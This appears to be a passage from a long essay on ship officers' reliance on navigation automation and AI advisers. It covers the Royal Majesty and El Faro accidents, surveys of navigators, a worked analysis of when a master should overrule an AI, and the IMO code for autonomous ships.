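An officer who judges each warning separately never puts the chance that something is wrong above 1%, but one who remembers the earlier warnings is nearly certain by the third, assuming the warnings share no innocent cause. Even a 1% chance of a $7 million grounding should have been enough to make the ship's officer walk to the chart room and check. Switching the radar from its six-mile to its twelve-mile range would have shown him Nantucket.

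The NTSB wrote that the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display". In its finding of probable cause, it blamed the officers, the company's failure to train them, and faults in the design of the bridge system.

The master visited or telephoned the bridge several times that evening, checked the plotted positions and the map, and asked about both buoys. His standing orders required officers to report any buoy they failed to see, so he avoided the mistake made on the Herald of Free Enterprise, where the lack of a report was taken to mean that all was well. But the plots, the map and his officers' confidence all depended on one antenna cable that had come loose, and one of the answers he got was a lie. He had full authority to turn the ship at any moment but no independent evidence that he should.

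His own skill was intact. When the ship suddenly swerved at about 22:20, he ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar, saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away and ordered hard right rudder, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. Once he doubted the display, he needed less than five minutes to discover that it was wrong. The chief officer had been at sea since 1971 and had spent years on ships built in the 1950s, so he must have known the older methods too. The two men had lost the habit of checking, apparently within three and a half years of reliable GPS service.

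The second officer is a less clear case. The cruise line had hired him in May and let him stand watches alone after three weeks. He had learned the system by using it while it worked. In the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, investigators noted that the company had bought none of the manufacturer's training and that he had probably had very little experience of malfunctions.

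### The El Faro and the age of the data

The Royal Majesty's officers had a display that was wrong, while the captain of the cargo ship El Faro had one that was out of date, although fresher information was a few steps away. The ship left Jacksonville, Florida, for Puerto Rico on 29 September 2015 and sank two days later in Hurricane Joaquin, killing all 33 people on board.

The captain of El Faro followed the storm mainly on a program called the Bon Voyage System, which drew the hurricane's track and the ship's route on a map. Its files went only to his e-mail address. A satellite terminal on the bridge received the US National Hurricane Center's advisories as text. The NTSB's *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro* (2018), an illustrated summary of the investigation, explains that the program's storm data was typically six hours behind other sources when the vendor sent a file, and aged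 further until the captain downloaded it. The vendor would also send current forecasts on request, but no one aboard requested one on that voyage, according to NTSB testimony to the US Senate.

The investigators matched four of the captain's downloads to the text advisories that contained the same storm data.

| Captain downloaded the file | File had been waiting for | Same data issued or received as text | Age of the data |
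|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September, 06:08 | 1 hour | 29 September, 16:51 | 13 hours |
| 30 September, 17:47 | 45 minutes | 30 September, 10:56 | 7 hours |
| 1 October, 04:45 | 5 hours 40 minutes | 30 September, 16:54 | 12 hours |
| 1 October, 06:09 | 1 hour | 30 September, 22:53 | 7 hours |

(Intervals are approximate.)

The data in the third file matched an advisory that put the sustained winds at 75 knots. Less than two minutes after the captain downloaded the file, the bridge terminal received an advisory that put them at 105. Wind force rises with the square of wind speed, so the higher figure meant nearly twice the force against the side of the ship. Shortly afterwards, the captain complained of "conflicting reports" about the position of the storm's centre. The reports differed at least partly because one was about 12 hours older than the other.

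The captain may not have known about the six-hour lag. Simpson, in *El Faro Captain Ignored Storm Reports Before Sinking*, reports that investigators found the ship's officers were unaware of it. The NTSB's *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017) found that the company had no effective training programme for the software. But it also found that the ship was receiving enough weather information for the captain to choose a route, and that he did not use the most current information.

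The newest forecasts were not very good either. PassageMaker, a boating magazine, quotes the US Coast Guard's finding that the program's maker had used the hurricane centre's forecasts for Joaquin, which later proved inaccurate. A captain who read every advisory as it arrived would still have had a poor idea of where the storm was going, but he would have seen sooner that it was getting stronger.

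His junior officers did see that. On the evening of 30 September, the third mate noticed that another weather service gave winds of about 85, while the captain's program gave 50. He telephoned the captain twice after 23:00 and suggested a more southerly course. The second mate called at 01:20, after hearing on satellite radio that the hurricane had strengthened, and also suggested turning south. The captain refused both suggestions and did not return to the bridge until 04:09. By then he believed the ship was on the less dangerous "back side" of the storm.

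El Faro's captain had a detailed map of the storm, so unlike the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, he had no reason to think of himself as uninformed. His officers had better information, but he did not recognise this, so they had no real authority. The NTSB criticised him for not giving their suggestions enough weight, and thought the officers might have improved his grasp of the situation by being more assertive.

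A working wind gauge could have settled part of the argument. In the northern hemisphere, the centre of a storm lies roughly to the right of a person facing the wind, so the wind's direction is independent evidence of the storm's position. El Faro's gauge did not work properly, and the captain knew not to trust it. The NTSB held the company responsible for not making sure the ship had a working one.

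The NTSB found no direct evidence that the company had pressed the captain about the schedule, but added that "inherent pressure could have influenced" his decision to continue despite the weather. Its statement of probable cause does not mention the schedule. A month earlier, the captain had taken a less direct route through the Old Bahama Channel to avoid another storm, so he did not always put punctuality first. This time he asked the office for permission to use that channel on the way home, but did not ask to use it on the way out. He didn't need permission to use it for safety, but his request suggests that he may have thought he did.

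### Navigators who tried an AI adviser

The two accidents show what dependence can lead to, but not how common dependence is. Researchers have studied what navigators think of systems that recommend a manoeuvre, mostly by asking them.

*Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support* (Aylward, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, drew on 65 bridge officers and 16 operators of vessel traffic services. In one of its studies, 19 navigators took ships through simulated encounters of about 25 minutes each, some with a collision-avoidance adviser and some without. Each encounter involved three ships, each with a participant on the bridge. The adviser, which Wärtsilä was developing, calculated safe changes of course or speed by assuming that other ships would hold theirs. Modern systems can do much more, so the study is now mainly useful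 for its findings about the navigators.

They liked the adviser when it agreed with them, and one compared it to having a co-pilot. If it disagreed with their plan early in an encounter, they tended to dismiss it, and some called it potentially dangerous. They were more tolerant of later disagreement if it had agreed with them at first. Their trust therefore depended partly on whether the adviser agreed or disagreed first, which doesn't show whether it is right. People would be very patient with a system that performed well for a year and then began to make errors.

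The study has limits. All 19 participants were Swedish men, seven of them students, and they sailed in calm weather with good visibility. The main evidence comes from group interviews, not from a count of how often they followed bad advice. The participants worried about complacency and over-reliance, but nearly all found the system easy to use.

### The Antwerp survey

A newer survey found a similar mixture of goodwill and worry. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak, Van Rooy and Saroukanoff, 2026) surveyed students and professionals connected with the Antwerp Maritime Academy between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half were captains or watch officers, and half of those who gave their experience had spent more than six years at sea.

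Survey participants imagined being a ship's master who arrives on the bridge late because the officer on watch delayed calling. They looked at still images from an electronic chart and from ships' position broadcasts, and wrote down what worried them and what they would do. They then saw the same images with an AI recommendation and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced the recommendation. The first encounter was straightforward. The second involved four other ships, a fishing boat and a buoy close by.

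The participants were not ready to rely on the assistant, though they did not distrust it. On a five-point scale, the median response was 2 (mild disagreement) to negative statements about the assistant, such as that it was deceptive or suspicious, and 3 (neutral) to positive statements about trusting it. Trust was about the same after the crowded encounter as after the simple one, and Jirak and colleagues found no significant difference by age or time at sea.

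Their written comments were more divided. Some expected the assistant to give young officers confidence, or to save time that an officer could spend on things the system had no information about. Others feared that it would replace the officer's own thinking. One wrote that junior officers would "no longer learn to judge traffic situations", and another predicted loss of skill and lower standards.

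Opinions of this kind are useful for designing equipment, but they cannot show what an officer will do when the equipment is wrong. The Antwerp assistant always gave the right answer. Most participants denied having changed their minds after seeing it, but this is not evidence of independence, because most had already reached the right answer themselves. The survey also asked whether they would override the assistant if their own view differed, but their answers show only what they intended to do. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty was also describing his own behavior when he said that he compared his two receivers.

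People may also misjudge who is likely to depend too much on machines. The comments about dependence were often about junior officers, yet the Royal Majesty's master and chief officer had gone to sea decades earlier, and both relied on the map. The experienced recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study made the opposite mistake, relying too little on a good tool. A navigator cannot learn from a survey which of these mistakes they are likely to make.

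### Jamming and false positions

Some of the Antwerp participants worried that an adviser with faulty inputs would give bad advice. They mentioned sensor failures, as well as jamming, which drowns out satellite navigation signals, and spoofing, which replaces them with false ones. A jammed receiver can at least report that it has no valid position, as the Royal Majesty's did, but a spoofed one may display the wrong position without detecting any fault.

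How much a false satellite position matters to an AI adviser depends on the advice. The adviser can calculate the risk of a collision from radar alone. To keep the ship clear of a shoal, it needs to know where the ship is on the chart, and a false position will spoil that advice however capable the system is. Advice based on other ships' position broadcasts is also at risk, because those ships get their positions from satellites. The adviser in the Gothenburg simulator depended on such broadcasts because the researchers could not connect it to the radar for technical reasons.

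The master may therefore be right to trust the adviser about a ferry and distrust it about a sandbank in the same minute. A recommendation to turn to starboard does not by itself show which inputs it rests on. If the turn would avoid the ferry but put the ship on the sandbank, the master needs a visual bearing or a depth reading to find out in time. The Royal Majesty's depth alarm could have given perhaps 40 minutes' warning, but somebody had left it set to zero, the setting used in port.

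Electronic charts have the same weakness, because they normally use a satellite position to place the ship on the chart. In a 2021 study of how officers use these charts, British and Danish accident investigators highlighted the risks of complacency and over-reliance. Navigators in the Gothenburg study thought many of the charts' functions were already poorly understood, and several wanted better training on existing equipment before getting another system. That seems reasonable, because an AI adviser that draws on a badly configured chart will pass on the chart's errors in a more persuasive form.

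### Lost habits and lost skills

None of this research measured whether navigators lose skill. That would require testing the same officers over several years, with and without an adviser, but the studies in Gothenburg and Antwerp lasted hours or minutes for each participant. The fear is reasonable, but the only evidence for it here is what experienced people expect.

Not using a skill is different from having lost it. The Royal Majesty's master could still find his position as soon as he tried. In the effort model of Athey and colleagues, a person like him starts searching again when the adviser becomes less reliable, because searching is still as easy as before. If the skill has faded, the search is slower and more likely to fail, so checking late helps the master less.

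Today's masters learned to judge traffic before AI advisers arrived, so they can compare a recommendation with what they would have done. A cadet who trains beside an adviser may never develop that judgement, but will one day be a master with the same legal authority. But a cadet who works out a manoeuvre before comparing it with the system's answer could get far more practice than earlier generations did. Pedersen's feedback to captains at Seaspan was roughly this kind of training. The order matters because a cadet who sees the answer first has much less to work out.

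### What the casualty records add

The Nautical Institute's *The evidence, the gaps and the way forward* is the first report from STEER, a project on how technology affects seafarers. The report's main figures appear in *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology* (2026), a press release from the institute published by The Maritime Executive. The researchers reviewed 471 maritime casualties from 2005 to 2025 and identified technology as the direct cause in 35, or about 7%. Of those 35 cases, 89% involved failures of safety management and 77% involved inadequate resources. About 43% of all 471 casualties involved at least one human-factor cause connected with equipment or working conditions.

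These figures make it hard to blame the machines alone. But the 89% would be more informative alongside the equivalent figure for the other 436 casualties, because investigators who look for management failures usually find some. A collection of accidents also can't show how many others the same technology prevented, so the review is better evidence about how technology fails on ships than about whether ships should carry it.

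The institute found that technology-related casualties had more to do with people misusing, misunderstanding or ignoring a system than with broken hardware. The NTSB's report on the Royal Majesty had already cited a study of 100 marine casualties in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35, most often through misuse or non-use of radar.

However, misusing a system and ignoring one can call for opposite remedies. The Royal Majesty's officers trusted their equipment too readily, and a general warning to trust it less might have led one of them to check the Loran-C receiver. El Faro's captain had two machines that gave conflicting information, and he trusted the wrong one. Telling him to trust machines less would not have helped him choose between them, and might have made him doubt the terminal with the newer advisory.

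## When a less-informed commander should overrule the adviser

The captain of El Faro twice refused advice from officers who had newer information than he did. Cases like his support an argument against giving a less-informed master the last word at all:

1. The adviser is right more often than the master.
2. A rational person defers to whoever is right more often.
3. So whenever the master overrules the adviser, the expected outcome gets worse.
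4. An authority that its holder should never use is empty.

The argument applies even to a rested, conscientious master with an understanding employer. Such a master would keep the legal right to decide but would do best never to use it.

The argument for always deferring to the better-informed adviser is weaker than it looks. An adviser can be right more often than the commander over a year and still be wrong on the nights when ice covers its cameras. Counting who is right more often also ignores how much harm each mistake does. And the power to overrule may be worth keeping even if the commander should rarely use it.

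### Knowing best and being in charge

"Authority" can mean expertise or command. A pilot is an authority on the harbour's currents, while the master has authority over the ship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one form of authority over people as the power to impose duties on them by issuing directives, which even an accurate weather forecast does not do.

Superior knowledge might still be a reason to obey. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that a justified authority must help people do what they already have reason to do. His main test, the normal justification thesis, is whether people would comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following the authority's directives than by following their own judgement. If so, the directive replaces their judgement and is not just one more thing to weigh. A commander who overrules the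 adviser whenever a hunch feels strong brings back many of the errors that deference would have removed.

By this test, a good AI adviser seems to be a legitimate authority on avoiding collisions, because the master already has every reason to avoid them and would do so more reliably by following its advice. Raz adds a second condition, that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. That might be a reason to let people choose their own career or spouse, but it is hardly a reason to let a master choose the course in front of a tanker. But an adviser may pass the test in open water and fail it in a river mouth, so passing in one setting does not justify deferring to it everywhere.

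Raz also distinguished clear mistakes from great ones in an earlier book, *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). If exactly one number in a long addition has a decimal fraction, anyone can tell, without adding the numbers again, that a whole-number total is wrong. Yet a total can be off by thousands without anyone noticing. Likewise, a ship's master need not be the better navigator to reject a recommendation that places the ship on dry land.

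The political philosopher David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, denies that knowing best puts anyone in charge. He calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks the expert, "what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than the patient, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund explains that some bosses have a good answer. A shipmaster's claim to command rests on maritime law and on the crew's agreement to serve under a master, whereas an AI adviser's claim would rest only on its record.

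This argument supports the master's right to decide, but it does not show that overruling the adviser is wise. A patient is entitled to refuse an operation even when refusing is foolish. Estlund's comparison with juries also gives an ignorant master only limited support. He argues that a verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach correct verdicts, and that people would have little reason to respect verdicts reached at random. By the same reasoning, a crew should normally obey a mistaken master, but they have less reason to do so if masters no longer know anything relevant to the decision.

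### What a disagreement shows

Suppose an AI adviser reports that the way ahead is safe and the master thinks it is dangerous. One encounter in 100 is dangerous, and missing a danger does 100 times as much harm as avoiding one that isn't there. The AI is right 99% of the time and the master 95%, in both safe and dangerous encounters. Their errors are independent, so the master is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong.

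In a million encounters, 10,000 are dangerous. The AI misses 100 of these, and the master spots 95 of those 100. But the master also raises a false alarm in 49,005 encounters that the AI correctly calls safe. So when the master sees danger and the AI does not, the master is right in 95 of 49,100 encounters, or about 0.2%. In these encounters, the average loss is 0.2 from following the AI and almost 1 from overruling it.

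Now suppose the ship enters conditions the AI wasn't designed for, and its accuracy falls to 70%. The master finds them harder too, but is still right 90% of the time. The AI now misses 3,000 of the 10,000 dangers. The master spots 2,700 of those, but also raises 69,300 false alarms. The chance of danger when they disagree rises to about 3.7%. The expected loss is 3.7 from following the AI and just under 1 from overruling it, so the master should turn.

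In general, if *p* is the share of encounters that are dangerous, *a* the AI's accuracy and *m* the master's, the odds of danger in such a disagreement are

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *a*) / *a*] × [*m* / (1 − *m*)]

The master should act if the odds of danger exceed the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss, a rule that *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) applies to radiologists. Here that ratio is 1 to 100, so the master should turn if the chance of danger is more than about 1%.

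With these costs, the rule is nearly the same as believing whoever is more accurate, because the rarity of danger (1 to 99) almost cancels the cost of missing it (100 to 1). But if a missed danger cost more than about 516 times as much as a needless detour, the master should overrule even the 99% AI. Such a ratio is realistic, since the grounding of the Royal Majesty cost about $7 million, roughly 900 times the daily cost of the Hill Harmony's slower route. A rational person therefore doesn't always defer to whoever is right more often.

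The same accuracies lead to a different answer when the AI warns of danger and the master sees none. With the AI 99% accurate and the master 95% accurate, the AI is right in 5% of these disagreements. The expected loss is 5 from ignoring the warning and less than 1 from heeding it. A master should therefore overrule a good adviser much more readily to add caution than to reduce it.

### Knowing when the adviser has become unreliable

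The calculations above assume that the master knows how reliable the AI is at any given moment. Otherwise, the master must follow one policy in all conditions. Over a million encounters in good conditions, always acting on the master's own alarms when the AI disagrees costs about 39,500 more than it saves. Over a million in bad conditions, it saves about 200,700 more than it costs. A master who cannot tell the two conditions apart should act on those alarms only if bad conditions make up more than about 16% of encounters. An AI that was unreliable that often would probably not stay on the market for long.

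If conditions are bad in only one encounter in 50, the master needs a warning sign before overruling the AI, such as salt on the camera lens, a coastguard broadcast about satellite jamming, or conflicting readings from two sensors. In the example, overruling on such a sign is worthwhile only if the sign is about ten times as common when the AI is unreliable as when it is working well. A vague feeling that something is wrong with the software would seldom meet that standard.

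Overruling therefore has value when the adviser has become less reliable and the master can tell. It also has value when the master has relevant information that the adviser lacks. For example, if nobody has entered a steering fault into the system, an AI that is working perfectly may still recommend a turn the ship cannot make. A third reason to overrule is that the master may accept the adviser's facts but disagree with its recommendation about what is worth risking.

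### When the master sees only the adviser's display

This changes if the master's judgement is not independent. A master who looks only at the AI's display may sometimes see danger because of a misreading or a nervous temperament, but these alarms contain no information about the sea. When an AI that is 99% accurate reports that the way is safe, the chance of danger is 0.01%, whatever this master thinks. If the AI is only 70% accurate, the chance is 0.43%, still below the 1% at which turning is worthwhile. This master would do better never to overrule the AI, even at 70% accuracy.

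Most masters will be somewhere between these extremes, because they share some evidence with the adviser. Overruling is then worthwhile only if the master catches enough of the dangers that the AI misses. In the bad conditions above, that means at least 23% of them, assuming the same rate of false alarms. If rain on the radar hides fishing boats from both, the master may catch far fewer. The master could still be right in nearly 90% of all encounters, since 99 in every 100 are safe, so a good overall score would not reveal the problem.

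*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* measures this overlap as the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the human already knows. In the paper's model, improving the AI leaves the overlap roughly unchanged if the AI keeps using the same sources. A better neural network connected to the same radar may therefore make fewer mistakes, but the master would be no more independent of it.

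The model also predicts how AI advice affects people who treat overlapping evidence as independent. If the overlap is small, the advice helps them until the AI becomes so good that it should decide alone. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and a stronger one makes them better, until automation again becomes the best choice. If the overlap is large, an AI-assisted human is never the best arrangement, and the work should pass directly from the human alone to the AI alone as the AI improves.

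That conclusion would be uncomfortable for maritime law, which keeps the master in command however good the AI becomes. But a shipping company can reduce the overlap between the master's information and the AI's by posting a lookout or giving the master a separate sensor. This could help considerably, as in the paper's example of a rare disease, where a doctor's evidence and an AI's evidence may each be too weak to justify treatment but strong enough together. Similarly, a faint radar echo and a lookout's glimpse of something in the water could together justify a turn.

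### How well people choose when to overrule

The calculations show when overruling the adviser would help, but people also have to recognise those cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the human-AI systems it examined, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

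On average, human-AI combinations did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The result depended on which was better alone: when it was the human, the combination beat the human alone by an average of 0.46, and when it was the AI, the combination fell short of the AI alone by an average of 0.54.

In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement. If that is right, the people who most need an adviser are the worst at knowing when to overrule it. Displaying the AI's confidence or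 an explanation of its answer didn't noticeably help.

These experiments used older AI systems and artificial tasks, and the pattern is an average over very different experiments. For a shipping company, the comparison with humans alone is also more relevant, since the law does not let it hand command to the AI. The human-AI combinations outperformed humans alone, with the largest gains where the AI was better than the human.

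Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without AI predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. Five senior radiologists set the standard for correct answers. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

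When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to them. The predictions improved diagnoses when the radiologists were unsure, and when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. But they made diagnoses worse when the AI was uncertain, and when the radiologists were already confident that a condition was absent. These gains and losses cancelled out.

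Two errors explain most of this. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both came largely from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the first error alone cannot make advice harmful, because a person who gives good advice too little weight still gains something from it. The second error can make advice harmful. They conclude that a hospital should leave most cases either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. A perfect combination of radiologist and AI would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so the radiologists did have something to add.

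The AI in that experiment dates from 2019, and today's systems are far better at many tasks. But *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that people in a new experiment still gave AI recommendations too little weight.

### Judges, call workers and hospital radiologists

Studies of real decisions are more useful for judging overrides, because the stakes are real and people can use everything they normally know. In the least encouraging one, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges chose their overrides no better than at random. The working-paper version also reports that the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

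Judges can see things that a risk score leaves out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026, *Man and Machine*). But they also react to a defendant's demeanour, which may mean little, and to their own tiredness. A shipmaster's extra information is just as mixed. The shipmaster may hear an engine noise that does mean trouble, but may also dislike the northern route because of one bad October there.

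Judges' record of overruling algorithms looks worse because the algorithms they use are not especially good. In a review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI in the radiology experiment scored 0.85 on the same scale. If most judges cannot improve on a mediocre tool by overruling it, there is little reason to assume that most masters can improve on a good one. Bail decisions differ from a master's, though, because a master often finds out within the hour whether the echo was a boat, while a judge may wait months to learn how a release turned out and never learns what a detained person would have done.

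Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied workers at a child-abuse hotline in the United States who screened calls with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had caused the tool to display some wrong scores, so the researchers could see whether the workers noticed. The workers' decisions generally moved towards the tool's assessments after it was introduced, but the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could check a score against the caller's account and the case records. By contrast, Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026).

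The largest recent study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), followed radiologists for several years after a hospital system introduced AI. It examined 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year, but 12% by the second year. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed 2% to 3% of the time throughout.

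The fall from 30% to 12% could mean the radiologists had learned how good the AI was, or that they had stopped checking it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell which. Patient deaths did not change noticeably, which is reassuring, but deaths are a crude test because many things besides a single scan affect whether a patient survives.

Radiologists who looked at a moderate share of the AI's alerts, measured by how often they moved the cursor over them, accepted 91% of its findings. Those who looked at few alerts and those who looked at many both accepted about 81%, though the first group may have been ignoring the AI and the second checking it carefully. A company that only counts its masters' overrides could therefore confuse a careless master with a careful one.

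Follow-up scans help a little in judging these overrides. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not find, and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that the new scan showed no clot. That might mean the override was wrong, or that treatment had dissolved the clot. A turn at sea can be just as hard to judge afterwards.

### Where collision-avoidance software falls short

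A ship's master most plausibly knows better than the adviser in traffic, where the right move depends on what other people will do. The collision regulations (COLREGs) set out who gives way to whom, but they also require ships to act "with due regard to the observance of good seamanship", a phrase they do not define. *The rise of digitalisation and automation in the shipping industry* (MacKinnon, Weber and Lundh, 2023) points out that nearly all navigators think they know what the phrase means and assume, sometimes wrongly, that others understand it the same way.

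*Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022) compared the Wärtsilä adviser's suggestions with the plans of the 19 navigators in the Gothenburg simulator. The suggestion matched the navigator's plan 72% of the time. In 11 of 29 runs, the navigators probably changed their plan to follow the adviser, and in 16 runs they carried out plans that none of its suggestions supported.

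One encounter shows how the software could get into difficulty. A ship called Alpha was overtaking another, Charlie, while a third, Bravo, approached head-on from 12 miles away. An overtaking ship may pass on either side, but two ships meeting head-on must both turn to starboard. Alpha had land to starboard, and a turn large enough to clear both ships would have taken it towards shallow water.

The adviser treated Charlie, the nearest ship, as the main threat to Alpha and suggested that Alpha turn to port. It applied the head-on rule to Bravo and suggested that Bravo turn to starboard. Alpha and Bravo were facing each other, so both turns led to the same side and could have created a new risk of collision. Each suggestion was sensible for the ship that received it, but the software did not account for their combined effect.

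The ships' tracks suggest that most navigators solved the problem differently. On Alpha, they seem to have expected Bravo's officer to notice the land and turn far enough to give them room to overtake Charlie on its port side. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this might break the collision regulations. There were also too few runs to draw statistical conclusions.

Across all the encounters, the navigators correctly predicted what other ships would do only about 60% of the time, so this doesn't prove that seafarers have knowledge the software lacks. They avoided trouble anyway, perhaps because they kept watching and adjusting. In 31% of cases they had to make a small or moderate change to their plan to avoid coming too close to another ship. Their advantage may have come more from not relying too heavily on their own predictions than from reading other people's intentions.

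The navigators all agreed that an algorithm could never have good seamanship, but this is not a strong argument because they defined good seamanship in different ways. A newer system than the one they tested could learn from millions of recorded tracks how ships actually behave in a particular strait, and it might well predict Bravo's turn better than they did. A master who overrules such a system would need a more specific reason than that software "doesn't understand seamanship".

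### Choices that accuracy does not settle

Better predictions would not settle whether software should recommend a manoeuvre that usually works but may break the rules, because that depends partly on who will answer for it if it fails. Other value judgements are less visible. The Wärtsilä adviser lets its user set how close another ship may come and how early to act. A wider margin generally leads to a larger change of course or speed, so somebody has to decide how much time and fuel an extra half mile of safety is worth.

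Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise argue, about risk scores in court, that how high a risk must be before a court treats it as high is a normative question, not an empirical one. In the worked example, suppose the master and the AI agree that there is a 0.5% chance of danger. If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as a needless detour, the ship should carry on, but if it is 300 times as bad, the ship should turn. A master who gives the crew's safety more weight than the programmers assumed may choose to turn without disputing any of the facts on the screen.

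This is a good reason for a human to have the last word, but masters can misuse it. A master who simply distrusts the AI's estimate may find it easier to call the disagreement a matter of values. Masters can also have bad priorities, such as putting the schedule before other people's safety. And where the AI's settings reflect careful public rules about acceptable risk, it isn't obvious that one person's preference on one night should replace them.

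Some decisions still cannot be made by a setting. Suppose an AI adviser estimates that launching a rescue boat in heavy seas has a 60% chance of saving two people and a 2% chance of killing one of the crew. The master may have no better estimates and should probably accept both figures. A more accurate adviser could narrow the uncertainty, but someone would still have to decide whether to send the crew.

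## The human master in the IMO code for autonomous ships

Under the IMO's new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code), a ship without a crew still has a master. The code keeps one human responsible for each ship, even if that person works in an office ashore. It also lists what people need to supervise the machines, including time and information. Neither the ISM Code nor SOLAS regulation V/34-1 guarantees those two things.

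### How the IMO kept the master

Most IMO rules assume that a ship has people aboard. In 2021 the organisation finished a scoping exercise on how its treaties would apply to ships with few or no crew. One of the most pressing problems was how to define "master" and "crew" when no one is on the bridge. In 2022 a joint working group of three IMO committees agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who need not always be on board but must have the means to intervene.

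The law of the sea left little room to abolish the master, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires each ship to be in the charge of a qualified master and officers. But Neves da Luz points out in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that UNCLOS does not make the bridge the legal source of command. On that reading, a flag state may let a master work ashore if the arrangement gives qualified people effective control of the ship.

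When the Maritime Safety Committee met in May 2026 to finish the Code, delegations generally supported doing so but had different concerns. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), one state raised the possibility of strict liability for the more autonomous ships and insisted on its right to regulate their entry into its waters. Delegations also called for effective human oversight in every mode of operation and warned against unintended barriers to new technology. The Cook Islands thought the draft neglected the human element and asked how the IMO would help large numbers of seafarers, particularly from developing countries, move into other work. One Sea, an industry association, wanted strict timelines for work on a binding code.

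The committee adopted the Code as resolution MSC.595(111), effective 1 July 2026. IMO (2026) stressed that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, "even if not on board". The Code is not binding, and its clauses use "should" throughout, but a flag state can make them conditions for approving a ship.

### Which ships the Code covers

IMO published the adopted text as an annex to the committee's report. The Code covers cargo ships that can, "to a varying degree", operate independently of human interaction, and any remote operations centre (ROC), where people off the ship can operate some or all of its functions. It applies only where the flag state finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. Extra automation brings a ship under the Code only if it augments or replaces something the crew aboard would otherwise do.

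An AI adviser is a borderline case under the Code, which counts equipment as autonomous if it can determine a "control action" without human intervention. Control actions include acquiring and analysing information, so a system that finds other ships and ranks them by risk could fit the definition even though an officer gives every order. But a flag state would probably treat it as ordinary equipment, since the SOLAS rules can accommodate it. The new provisions on time and information would then not apply to the master of a conventional ship who depends on an AI adviser, although that master may need them just as much.

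### What the Code adds for the master

The table compares the main clauses with the older rules.

| What the master needs | ISM Code and SOLAS | MASS Code |
|---|---|---|
| The final say on safety | The company must state that the master has it | The company should consider how to maintain it (11.2.3.5) |
| Freedom from interference | V/34-1 forbids interference | No new rule |
| Information | No general right to it | "Sufficient information", and software that delivers it accurately and in time (8.7.4, 10.7) |
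| Time to understand the situation | No rule | "Ample time" (8.7.4) |
| Warnings | Alarms for equipment failures | Access to alerts at all times, including alerts that a critical system is near its limits (13.3.9, 13.4.1) |
| A way to take over | Immediate manual steering in hazardous situations | A simple, independent and immediate override of the navigation system (16.5) |
| Records | A voyage data recorder on many ships | Records that also cover automated decisions, kept for at least 30 days (9.10) |

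The clause on overriding authority adds the least. It appears in a list of things a company should consider when looking after its personnel, just before emotional pressure and stress. The master still keeps this authority, because the MASS Code supplements the ISM Code.

Clause 8.7 adds that the people responsible for an autonomous ship should be able to understand the system's outputs, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override. Under clause 10.7, software designers should make this possible. These provisions are more specific than the ISM Code's "necessary support", so an official approving a ship can ask what the master will see on the screen and how the master could tell if it is wrong.

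The provisions on warnings could help the master judge when to overrule a system that is usually right. Each autonomous system should have an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it can work as intended. It should detect whether it is inside that range, and an alert should follow if a critical system leaves it or is about to. This could work well for wind speed or a dirty camera, if designers set limits for them and sensors can measure them. It would not have helped on the Royal Majesty, where the autopilot kept receiving positions that looked normal.

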